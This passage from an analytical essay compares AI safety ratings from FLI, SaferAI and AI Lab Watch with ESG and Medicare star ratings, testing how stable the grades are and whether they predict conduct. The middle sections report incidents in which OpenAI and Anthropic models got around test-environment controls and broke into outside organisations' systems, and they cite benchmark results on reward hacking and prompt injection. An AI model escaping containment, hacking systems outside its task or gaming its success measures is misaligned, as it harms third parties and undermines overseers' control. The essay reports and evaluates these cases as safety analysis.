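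SaferAI also uses another rater's work. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch when they report that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded thresholds that xAI included in a draft of its framework but dropped from the final version.

The Safety Frameworks domain makes up one sixth of FLI's overall score. The research indicator is one of four in its domain, so it adds another 1/24 if the indicators are weighted evenly. About a fifth of FLI's score (5/24) therefore comes from subjects where FLI has borrowed from the other two raters.

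This borrowing doesn't explain why the rankings are similar. If you remove Safety Frameworks from FLI's July 2026 index and average the other five domains, the five companies stay in the same order. The reviewers clearly didn't copy SaferAI's opinion of Meta and Google DeepMind either.

Shared mistakes are a bigger worry. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a paragraph in a framework, FLI's reviewers might never have seen it. All three raters also depend heavily on the companies' own documents, so a misleading system card could fool both FLI and AI Lab Watch. They are also all concerned with extreme risks, which affects what they look for. A rater who cared mostly about privacy or discrimination might produce quite a different ranking.

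If the errors of any two of the three raters had a correlation of 0.5, averaging all three would reduce the error only as much as averaging 1.5 independent raters, since 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5. The 0.5 is invented, but some correlation is almost certain, so good ratings from all three are weaker evidence for a company than good ratings from three independent raters would be.

### What ESG ratings suggest about the disagreement

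Investors have had a similar problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance criteria. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. One agency could rate a company as responsible while another rated it as mediocre. If a bank ties the interest on a loan to an ESG rating, for instance, the amount a company pays can depend on which agency's rating the bank uses.

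These are correlations between the scores themselves. The correlation between SaferAI's scores and those in FLI's July 2026 index is 0.87, well above the ESG average. But it is based on only five companies, which differ a great deal. FLI found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so most raters would probably put it below Anthropic. The ESG agencies had a much harder task because they rated 924 companies, many of them similar.

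To find out why the agencies disagreed, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They then split the disagreement into three parts. *Scope* is disagreement about what to include, as when one agency counts lobbying and another doesn't. *Measurement* is when two agencies score the same thing differently, perhaps because one judges labour practices by staff turnover and the other by lawsuits. *Weight* is disagreement about how much each thing should matter. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

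Five AI companies are too few to estimate these percentages from, but the same distinctions help with the case of Meta and Google DeepMind. Weight hardly matters there, because Google DeepMind has a better grade than Meta in all six of FLI's domains and a better score in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories. No choice of weights would put Meta ahead in either rating. Weighting AI Lab Watch's seven categories equally would also leave the top three companies in the same order, with 26%, 20% and 15%, and would put Meta and xAI level at 4%.

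SaferAI's order is easier to change because Meta's and Google DeepMind's scores are so close. If risk treatment counted for 35% of the score instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would move ahead of Meta.

Scope matters more, and it explains most of the gap between the two companies on AI Lab Watch. Google DeepMind's better score for safety research accounted for 2.7 points of its overall lead of about 3.6. Scope probably also helps to explain why Stein-Perlman put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. Ratings of models rather than companies can differ even more. iAfrica reported that on Gray Swan's tracker, Google's models were the best at resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in places like web pages to hijack a model) but did poorly on reward hacking (gaming a task's measure of success).

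Differences in scope needn't worry a reader much. Stelling and colleagues argue that the ratings complement each other because they measure different things, which is a fair point about scope. An investor who cares about written commitments can use SaferAI's ratings, and one who cares about research can use the research row on AI Lab Watch.

Differences in how raters measure the same thing are harder to excuse. SaferAI puts Meta's framework slightly ahead of Google DeepMind's, while FLI's reviewers put it a full grade behind. Readers can't resolve this conflict by deciding what they care about, because both raters are judging which framework is better.

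Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found one possible cause, which they called a rater effect. An agency that gave a company a high score in one category was more likely to give it high scores in others, as if its overall impression had influenced the individual scores. The same could happen with AI ratings, because some of FLI's reviewers grade several domains and one SaferAI researcher did the first scoring for three of the four dimensions. Anthropic leads five of FLI's six domains. It may be better at most things, but a reviewer who already thinks of Anthropic as careful might also interpret an ambiguous passage more favorably.

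FLI and SaferAI could find out why they disagree by having two of FLI's reviewers score the Meta and Google DeepMind frameworks on SaferAI's 65 criteria, without seeing SaferAI's marks. Comparing the marks would show which criteria caused the disagreement. If the marks matched but the reviewers still preferred Google DeepMind's framework, the criteria would be missing something the reviewers value.

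## Are the grades far enough apart, and steady enough, to tell companies apart?

The Future of Life Institute's grades clearly separate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from the other companies. They are much worse at separating the other companies from one another. FLI has published four editions of its index, starting with the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), so its grades can be checked for steadiness as well as spread:

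| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
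| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Reviewers who joined | – | Hadfield-Menell | Li, Zeng | Trager |
| Reviewers who left | – | Bengio, Kasirzadeh | none | Hadfield-Menell, Newman |

Anthropic has come first every time. Google DeepMind was second in 2024, but OpenAI has been second since, ahead of third place by 0.23 to 0.34 grade points. In the last two editions, these three scored well above the other companies. Google DeepMind, in third, led the fourth-placed company by 0.91 in December 2025 and by 0.69 in July 2026.

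In December 2025, the scores of the companies ranked fourth to eighth were all within 0.19 of one another. By July, those five scores had changed by 0.33 on average, more than the entire gap between them, while the top three had changed by 0.04. The order of the five in December barely predicted their order in July, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

Whether the top performers pulled further ahead in the December 2025 edition depends on how the gap is measured. Cumming's headline said they had widened it, and the gap between third and fourth place did grow, from 0.53 to 0.91. But DeepSeek and Z.ai gained more than any of the leaders, and the gap between the average of the top three and the average of the other four companies graded in both editions shrank from 1.35 to 1.25.

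### Crowding at the bottom

Every average below 0.7 is an F, so companies with very different averages can get the same grade. In July 2026, xAI and Mistral both got Fs, although xAI's score was almost twice Mistral's. In that edition, 18 of the 36 domain grades for the six lower-scoring companies were Fs.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published domain scores to two decimals in its July 2025 edition, and they show that an F can cover a wide range. In Existential Safety, OpenAI's 0.67 and DeepSeek's 0 were both Fs, while Google DeepMind's 0.77 was a D-. FLI blamed OpenAI's deteriorating safety culture for its drop from a D- the year before, but a D- starts at 0.7, so the drop could have been as small as 0.03.

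DeepSeek scored exactly 0 in four of the six domains in that edition, which means every reviewer who graded it in those domains gave it an F. Its scores there can't fall any lower, however badly it behaves.

### What the cut-offs do

In July 2026 OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. The Future of Life Institute's table marks the lower grade with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but neither got an arrow because neither score crossed a grade cut-off.

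Of the 30 overall scores FLI has published, 12 are within 0.05 of a grade cut-off. Five of those 12 are from July 2026, including the scores of the top four companies.

Anthropic's overall score has been within 0.06 of a B- three times in a row. In December 2025 it scored 2.67. With five reviewers per domain, one reviewer giving it a B instead of a C in one domain would have added 0.033, just about enough for a B-. FLI has twice pointed out that no company scored above a C+, and in July 2026 it said this underscored how far even the strongest companies were from adequate safety. The companies may well be far from it, but Anthropic's D+ for Existential Safety is better evidence of that than an overall C+ that was 0.04 short of a B-.

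### Changing the weights

FLI's six domains count equally, though a reader might reasonably disagree. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risks could leave out Current Harms.

The July 2026 domain results are only letters, but they are enough to estimate the overall scores without the Current Harms domain. Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 is an average of six domain scores, which add up to 5.28. Its C- for Current Harms means at least 1.7 and less than 2.0, so without that domain its average would be between (5.28 − 2.0) / 5 = 0.66 and (5.28 − 1.7) / 5 = 0.72. Alibaba Cloud also got a C- and would have 0.64 to 0.70. xAI got an F, so it would lose less and have 0.64 to 0.78.

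Any of the three could then come first, so xAI's place behind the two Chinese companies depends on a domain where reviewers marked it down over sexual images of minors made with Grok. Those images justify a low grade, but they are little evidence of whether xAI would notice that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Dropping a whole domain is a harsh test. If Current Harms counted half as much as the other domains, xAI would score at most 0.71 and the other two at least 0.77, so xAI would still rank below them.

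A reader who cares mostly about present harms would want to give that domain more weight. Meta did worse than Z.ai in it, with a D-, but the domain would have to make up at least 38% of the overall score for Z.ai to overtake Meta.

The order of the top four companies is much more stable. Removing any one of the six domains leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same order, ahead of the other five companies. OpenAI leads Anthropic only in Risk Assessment, which would have to count for more than half of the total to put OpenAI first.

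For July 2025, the effect of removing one domain can be calculated exactly. Removing any one of the six domains except Information Sharing leaves the order of the seven companies unchanged, although without Governance xAI would lead Meta by just 0.01. Without Information Sharing, Meta would overtake xAI, by 1.07 to 1.02. In December 2025, removing Information Sharing would have moved Meta from sixth place to fourth, with a score of at least 1.12 against at most 1.00 for xAI and Z.ai.

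SaferAI's ratings can be tested in the same way, since Stelling and colleagues weight their four dimensions equally. These are the averages for the top nine companies with one dimension removed:

| Company | Published score | Without risk identification | Without risk analysis | Without risk treatment | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 37.0% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 29.3% |
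| OpenAI | 33% | 33.7% | 35.0% | 31.7% | 32.7% |
| G42 | 24% | 26.7% | 26.3% | 24.3% | 19.7% |
| Meta | 21% | 20.7% | 19.3% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 21.7% | 19.7% | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| xAI | 16% | 14.0% | 14.3% | 19.7% | 16.0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 16.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 13.0% |

The dimension scores are rounded to whole percentages, so each of these averages could be off by up to half a point.

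Removing governance from the score moves OpenAI ahead of Anthropic into first place, leaves Meta tied with Google DeepMind, and drops G42 from third to fifth. Reducing governance's weight from 25% to less than about 19% would be enough to put OpenAI first.

Google DeepMind ranks anywhere from joint third to seventh, depending on which dimension is removed. But Anthropic and OpenAI stay in the top two whichever dimension is removed, and Magic, Naver and Cohere stay in the bottom three. The seven companies in between are hard to rank, and their published scores span only eight points.

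### Did the companies change, or did the index?

According to the July 2026 report, keeping the indicators largely stable lets the index track how companies' practices change over time. That claim is most plausible for the last two editions, because FLI only added two indicators between them.

Axios reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Changes in rank are a poor guide to changes in score. Meta would have come fourth in July even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had both dropped below that. In December, xAI would have fallen from fourth place to last if its score had been just 0.20 lower.

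The scores did change substantially, though. Meta's rose by 0.22 and xAI's fell by 0.52. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, explain little of this. Both are in the Current Harms domain, where Meta's grade fell from a D+ to a D-, so they may have made its overall gain smaller. xAI had an F in that domain in both editions, so its domain score fell by less than 0.7, which accounts for less than 0.12 of its 0.52 overall loss.

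The change of reviewers could have mattered more. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left the panel, and Robert Trager joined it. Suppose all eight December reviewers graded xAI in every domain, and the two who left gave it a C on average. The other six would have averaged 0.89. If the new reviewer had given xAI an F in every domain, its score would have dropped to 0.77 even if no one else changed their grades. Even this extreme case doesn't bring the score down to 0.65, but it would account for 0.40 of the 0.52 points.

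The remaining reviewers may also have become stricter. Of the eight companies in both editions, six got a lower grade for Risk Assessment in July, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both went from a B to a C+. Some of the drop may reflect worse testing. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run human uplift trials (experiments on how much a model helps people do something dangerous) on the models the institute assessed, whereas a year earlier it had praised Anthropic for running one. Or the tests may have been no worse than before but less adequate for more capable models.

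Grades for safety frameworks give a rough check of consistency, because some companies' documents didn't change between the two editions. OpenAI got a C+ both times for the same framework, but xAI's grade fell from a D+ to a D. Alibaba Cloud's grade rose from an F to a D-, although it had no framework in either edition. Reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team, which is reasonable but is separate from having a framework.

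On the whole, Meta's rise looks real. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet had almost no detail on how Meta had tested Llama 4 for help with weapons or cyberattacks. By July 2026, reviewers noted that Meta had done more testing, in-house and with outsiders. Meta had also rewritten its framework and answered the institute's survey for the first time. Its grades rose in four domains, while those of most companies ranked near it fell.

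xAI's fall is harder to interpret. Some of it may be xAI's own doing, since it stopped answering the survey. Reviewers also complained of gaping holes in its risk assessment, such as having no data on whether its models could automate AI research. But DeepSeek lost even more, 0.55 points, after gaining 0.65 in the edition before.

DeepSeek's temporary rise is hard to explain by anything the company did. In December the Future of Life Institute gave it credit for helping to set standards and for its employees becoming more outspoken about AI risks. The institute also told DeepSeek to start publishing system cards and basic evaluations of its models. A D in Risk Assessment seems generous for a company that still needed this advice, and the F it got both before and after seems more accurate.

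### Older editions are even harder to compare

Between July and December 2025, FLI moved its indicator on lobbying from the governance domain to Information Sharing. In July, its reviewers had weighted lobbying heavily in governance. They credited Anthropic and xAI for at least partly supporting a Californian AI safety bill, and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing regulation.

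The Future of Life Institute's December governance grades no longer counted lobbying, and all five moved in the direction you would expect from that change. Anthropic fell from an A- to a B- and xAI from a C- to a D, while OpenAI rose from a C- to a C+, Google DeepMind from a D to a C- and Meta from a D- to a D. There were other reasons too, such as Google DeepMind sharing details of its whistleblowing policy. But anyone who took Anthropic's lower grade as a sign that its governance had got worse was probably misled.

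The first edition is the least comparable with the others. It had a domain called Transparency & Communication, which became Information Sharing in July 2025, when FLI also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33. Anthropic had a D+ in the old domain and an A- in the new one seven months later. That increase accounts for at least 0.33 of the 0.51 points its overall score gained.

### Which differences hold up

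The gap between the top three companies and everyone else is the most reliable result in FLI's index. In all three editions since July 2025, removing any single domain still leaves a gap and keeps the top three in the same order. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is the least certain part of this ranking. It has never been more than 0.34, and Google DeepMind was ahead in 2024, under a rather different method.

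SaferAI's scores support ranking Anthropic and OpenAI high, but not ranking one firmly above the other. They also don't support a clear lead for Google DeepMind over Meta, although FLI has put Google DeepMind at least 0.69 points ahead in every edition.

Meta stays fourth in the July 2026 ratings under every change of weights tried here except a very heavy emphasis on current harms. However, its fourth place is new, and Z.ai was marginally ahead of it in December.

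The order below Meta is mostly uncertain. Z.ai and xAI have both finished ahead of DeepSeek in all three editions that included it, though by only 0.10 and 0.15 in December 2025. Z.ai has been ahead of Alibaba Cloud both times, but by only 0.01 in July 2026. FLI would do better to list those two as tied, because that gap is far smaller than 0.13, the lower of the hypothetical standard errors calculated earlier.

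## Do higher-rated companies have better safety records?

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in both the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) index and SaferAI's ratings. In July 2026, they disclosed within ten days of each other that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The gap between the leading companies and the rest in FLI's index may be steady, but it is a sign of safety only if the leading companies cause less harm, or take more care to prevent it, than the others.

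### What a fair test would need

To test whether grades predict conduct, a researcher would compare the grades from one date with what the companies' systems did afterwards. FLI's July report has no section that does this for its earlier grades.

The order of events matters more now that FLI has an indicator for serious safety incidents. If FLI lowers a company's grade after an incident, the grade will match the company's safety record, but only because FLI already knew about the incident.

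The researcher would also need to count incidents in the same way for every company, which is difficult even for two companies. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations in a single record. OpenAI named one victim, Hugging Face, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) also got into other outside systems. The two companies are equal if the researcher counts disclosures, but if she counts organisations, the result depends on how many OpenAI's agents got into.

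A fair comparison of safety records would also count incidents per user. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and others encouraged self-harm in users who later died by suicide. A chatbot with 500 million users would probably attract about ten times as many such cases as an equally safe one with 50 million.

Serious incidents are also rare enough for luck to matter a lot. Suppose Southmere averages one a year and Northgate, which is half as safe, averages two. If incidents happen independently, Southmere will have at least as many as Northgate in about four years out of ten. Comparing all nine companies in FLI's index would help only a little. If the true rank correlation between grades and safety records were 0.5, a standard statistical test on nine companies would fail to detect it about three times in four.

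### The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and later brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to assess how the models had behaved.

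Anthropic began checking its own test records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. The OECD's entry attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments and dates them between April and July. Anthropic says it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and notified the three organisations four days later.

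### Why better-rated companies might have more incidents

These cases don't show that the ratings are backwards, partly because a model has to be very capable to break into a real company. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. A weaker model in the same badly configured test might have tried to break in and failed.

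Adjusting for capability helps readers judge how careful a company is, because it compares the company with others that handle equally dangerous models. The adjustment is wrong for readers who want to know which company is most likely to cause a disaster, since a careful company with a very dangerous model may still be the biggest threat.

Companies that test more have more chances for a test to go wrong. Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, or one for every 47,000. A company with the same incident rate that had done only 14,000 runs would have about a 74% chance of having no incidents.

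Both companies were running models with reduced safeguards, which is a sensible way to learn what a model can do but makes the tests more dangerous if the model escapes. FLI's July report praised Anthropic for "strong elicitation", so a company can earn a better grade for risk assessment by running these more dangerous tests.

A company's apparent safety record also depends on whether it looks for incidents. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, but its record appeared clean until it reviewed its logs in late July. Without that review, it might still appear clean. A fair comparison would need a similar review at the other seven companies in the index. OpenAI's case depended less on the company's own disclosure to become public, because Hugging Face could have reported the break-in itself.

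Anthropic also worked with an outside testing partner, Irregular. When several developers use the same contractor, a single mistake in its setup could cause incidents at all of them. Counting those incidents as independent failures would overstate the evidence.

All this makes the incidents weak evidence against the companies' order in the ratings, but it isn't evidence that the order is right.

### What the grades missed

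The incidents are much better evidence about what a C+ means. FLI's reviewers grade against absolute standards, so even the best company in a careless industry can get a poor grade. A C+ was never supposed to mean that a company was safe. eWeek's story on the July grades noted that a strong score for disclosure or governance doesn't show how a model will behave.

The problem at OpenAI had already started when the reviewers graded the company. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and OpenAI did not publish these details until 26 August. Axios adds that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. An outsider who read every public document in early June would have had little chance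 of discovering this.

But FLI might not have given the problem much weight even if it had known. OpenAI leads the index in Risk Assessment, thanks to its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. But none of the six indicators in that domain covers whether the company can keep a model contained during a test. The closest indicator, in Existential Safety, covers technical controls over models in internal use. Under even weighting, it counts for about 4% of the overall score (1/24).

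The written comments from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) were more useful here than the grade. In July, FLI advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before broad internal use. This advice identified unreleased models as a weak point, which the C grade alone didn't show. It didn't predict the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing. FLI also gave the top three companies twelve recommendations between them, and with that many, at least one will usually fit in hindsight.

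### Tests of models instead of companies

Tests of models avoid some of these difficulties. Anyone can send every model the same questions and score the answers the same way, so the outcome being measured and the exposure are the same for all of them.

FLI's Current Harms domain uses four sets of such tests. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench both come from Stanford, and AIR-Bench is based on government regulations and company policies. TrustLLM covers ethics as well as safety. A set from the Center for AI Safety includes tests of whether models stay honest under pressure.

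For its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed HELM Safety results for six companies' models. HELM Safety averages five tests, and nearly all the differences come from one of them, HarmBench:

| Model | Company's overall grade points, December 2025 | HarmBench | Lowest score on the other four tests | HELM Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
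| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2.31 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 2.08 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 1.02 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The rank correlation between the HELM averages and the company grades is about 0.7. Anthropic and OpenAI are at the top of both lists. But Google DeepMind's and Meta's models tied, although the companies' grades were almost a full point apart, and xAI's model came last, while the company ranked fourth of the six. The HELM results are also part of the evidence for the grades, but only a little of the agreement can come from this, since the benchmark counted for only 1/42 of the overall score under even weighting.

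HELM's version of HarmBench is easier than the benchmark's designers intended. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the original wraps each harmful request in 16 methods of attack, while HELM asks the model directly. The lab marks the HELM version as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Because the requests aren't disguised, a low score is still a bad sign, but a high score is weak evidence that a model could resist a determined attacker. FLI itself says to treat benchmark performance as a floor and acknowledges that benchmarks leave out harms such as AI-associated psychosis and users' loss of independent thinking.

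### Harder tests and the company grades

Tests that put more pressure on the models give mixed results. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares how well four companies' models resist jailbreaks. The safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, but those on Google DeepMind's and xAI's didn't, even though Google DeepMind had more than three times as many grade points as xAI in FLI's July index.

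How a company ranks in Gray Swan's December tracker depends heavily on the test. iAfrica reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, 0.8% over 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind.

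Google's very good result and its very poor one come from different models, so a customer can't use a single grade for Google to choose between its models. Anthropic's models did well in both of Gray Swan's tests and on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which fits the company's place in the ratings.

OpenAI's low rate of reward hacking is harder to interpret. A few months earlier, its models had ignored the goals of their assigned tasks and broken out of a test. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in its newer models, or 25 scenarios may be too few to reproduce it. The model behind the Hugging Face incident was also internal, so outsiders couldn't have tested it.

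The same model can appear more or less safe depending on the test. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compared models from several companies and concluded that safety varies with the language, the evaluation method, and whether the model works with text or images.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common methods of attack. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on refusals.

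If refusals counted twice as much as helpfulness (the real weight may differ), a model that refused everything would get 100% for refusals and 0% for helpfulness, or 67% overall. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would get 92% overall.

*RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) gave 19 models the same biology research prompts, which ranged from benign to dual-use (useful for both research and weapons). Individual models' refusal rates varied from 0.1% to 94.6%. Many biologists would find the model that refused 94.6% of the prompts useless. Three models also failed to refuse prompts that the researchers had included as ones any model should refuse.

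Artificial Analysis avoids the hardest of these cases by covering only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes its scores easier to defend, but they are little help with dual-use research, where developers find it difficult to decide what to allow. Artificial Analysis also leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy for now, because the right response depends more on judgement or context.

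Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, but it runs open models on its own computers without safety classifiers, the separate filters that can block dangerous requests or answers. This difference affects the comparison between companies. It is fair for judging the risk of misuse, since anyone who downloads an open model can run it without filters. But a business that uses an open model with good filters may be safer than the model's score suggests.

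Closed models have the reverse problem, because a test of the public service, with its usual classifiers and monitoring, reveals little about how a model behaves inside the company without them. Anthropic's models were running without these protections when they broke into the three organisations.

Refusal tests also require a harmful request. OpenAI's models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks, so nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face and they had no request to refuse. In a cybersecurity test, the testers usually want the model to attack something, so a model that refused would fail.

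In its launch article, Artificial Analysis wrote that recent incidents had shown models pursuing their goals persistently and resourcefully, often with harmful side effects. But the current version doesn't test for malicious tool calls, in which a model uses software to do something harmful. Artificial Analysis lists them as a subject for future versions. For now, a model could get a very high score for refusing to explain how to hack a company, even if it would hack one while doing another task.

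## What happened when ratings in other fields decided payments?

Regulators and banks have tied large sums to ratings of health insurers, hospitals, companies and bonds. Most of these ratings were based on far more data than the AI ratings are, but the companies that lost money still found many grounds to dispute them.

### Star ratings of private Medicare plans

About 35 million members of Medicare, the US federal health insurance for seniors and people with disabilities, have chosen a private plan. Every October, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, rates each insurer's contracts from one to five stars. One contract usually covers several plans. CMS uses up to 43 measures, according to its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026). They include how many members get cancer screenings, what members say in surveys and how well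 call centres handle test calls.

The stars began as a guide for people choosing a plan. Since 2012 they have also affected what the government pays insurers.

CMS first gives a contract whole stars on each measure. In the 2024 ratings, for example, one measure was whether members kept taking their diabetes medicine. A plan needed 80% for two stars, 85% for three, 87% for four and 91% for five, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Elevance Health, Inc., et al. v. Xavier Becerra* (2024). A plan with 87% therefore got the same four stars as a plan with 90%, but one more than a plan with 86%. CMS sets these cut-offs by looking for natural gaps in each year's scores, so a plan can lose a star because its rivals improved. CMS then takes a weighted average of the stars and rounds it to the nearest half star.

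To turn stars into money, the government sets a benchmark, the most it will pay per member in a county. Each plan bids the price at which it would cover an average member. A plan that bids below the benchmark gets its bid plus a share of the difference. Four stars raise the benchmark, usually by five percentage points of what traditional Medicare spends in the county, and some higher ratings also increase the plan's share. Suppose that traditional Medicare spends $1,000 a month per person, the ordinary benchmark is also $1,000, and a plan bids $900:

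| Stars | Benchmark | Plan's share of the difference | Monthly payment per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,000 | 50% | $950.00 |
| 3.5 | $1,000 | 65% | $965.00 |
| 4 | $1,050 | 65% | $997.50 |
| 4.5 or 5 | $1,050 | 70% | $1,005.00 |

The step from 3.5 to 4 stars is worth $32.50 per member per month, more than the other two steps combined. For a contract with 100,000 members, that is $39 million a year.

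The health policy organisation KFF estimates in *Medicare Will Spend More Than $13 Billion* (2026) that the bonuses will total at least $13.4 billion in 2026, about 2.3% of all payments to these plans. Investors watch the four-star threshold closely. In October 2026, the rating of Alignment Healthcare's largest contract, which covers about 81% of its members, dropped from 4 stars to 3.5. The company's shares fell 23% in after-hours trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *HUM Stock Soars, ALHC Sinks As CMS Star Ratings Redraw 2028 Bonuses*. Humana's shares rose by as much as 13% because its largest contract had gained a higher rating.

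### The insurers' lawsuits

Several insurers have sued over how CMS calculated their stars. The case brought by SCAN, a non-profit insurer in California, arose from two attempts to make the cut-offs steadier. CMS first limited how far a cut-off could move in a year, to five percentage points for most measures scored from 0 to 100. A year later, it began removing extreme outliers before setting the cut-offs. Most of the outliers were very low scores, so removing them raised some cut-offs by much more than five points. The limit didn't prevent this because CMS applied it to a recalculated version of the previous year's cut-offs instead of the actual ones.

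SCAN's rating fell from 4.5 stars to 3.5. If the limit had been applied to the actual cut-offs, SCAN would have received an extra star on two measures and 4 stars overall, making it eligible for about $250 million more. In *SCAN Health Plan v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2024), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed that the regulation required applying the limit to the actual cut-offs, and he didn't have to decide whether SCAN's care had improved or worsened.

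Elevance Health, a much larger insurer, won part of a similar case four days later. The judge told CMS to recalculate the rating of Elevance's Georgia plan, according to *Elevance Health gets partial victory in star ratings lawsuit* (Becker's Payer Issues). Elevance's executives had said its lower ratings could cost it up to $500 million in 2025 revenue. CMS then recalculated the 2024 ratings for all insurers.

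Elevance's next case was about rounding. One of its contracts averaged 3.749565 stars and needed 3.75 to round up to four. Elevance put the cost of missing the cut-off at $375 million or more, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Elevance loses Medicare Advantage star ratings challenge*. If 40 measures counted equally, one more star on one of them would have added 0.025 to the average, more than 50 times the shortfall. But CMS had applied its rounding rule correctly, and Elevance lost in August 2025. The judge said some contracts were virtually guaranteed to fall "a hair's breadth" short. Elevance appealed to a higher court (Elevance Health, *Notice of Appeal*, 2025).

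UnitedHealthcare sued over how CMS scored one test call. A French-speaking caller working for CMS reached a French-speaking agent at the company's call centre, but CMS counted the call as a failure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Grants UnitedHealth Group's Request for New 'Star Rating'*. The plans that shared the call centre got 4 stars instead of 5 on the call-centre measure, which lowered their overall ratings, according to EMARKETER's *Judge orders CMS to recalculate UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage star ratings*. The judge found that CMS had broken its own guidelines and ordered it to recalculate the ratings without the call. The government appealed in January 2025 and dropped the appeal three days later, according to Georgetown Law's record of the case.

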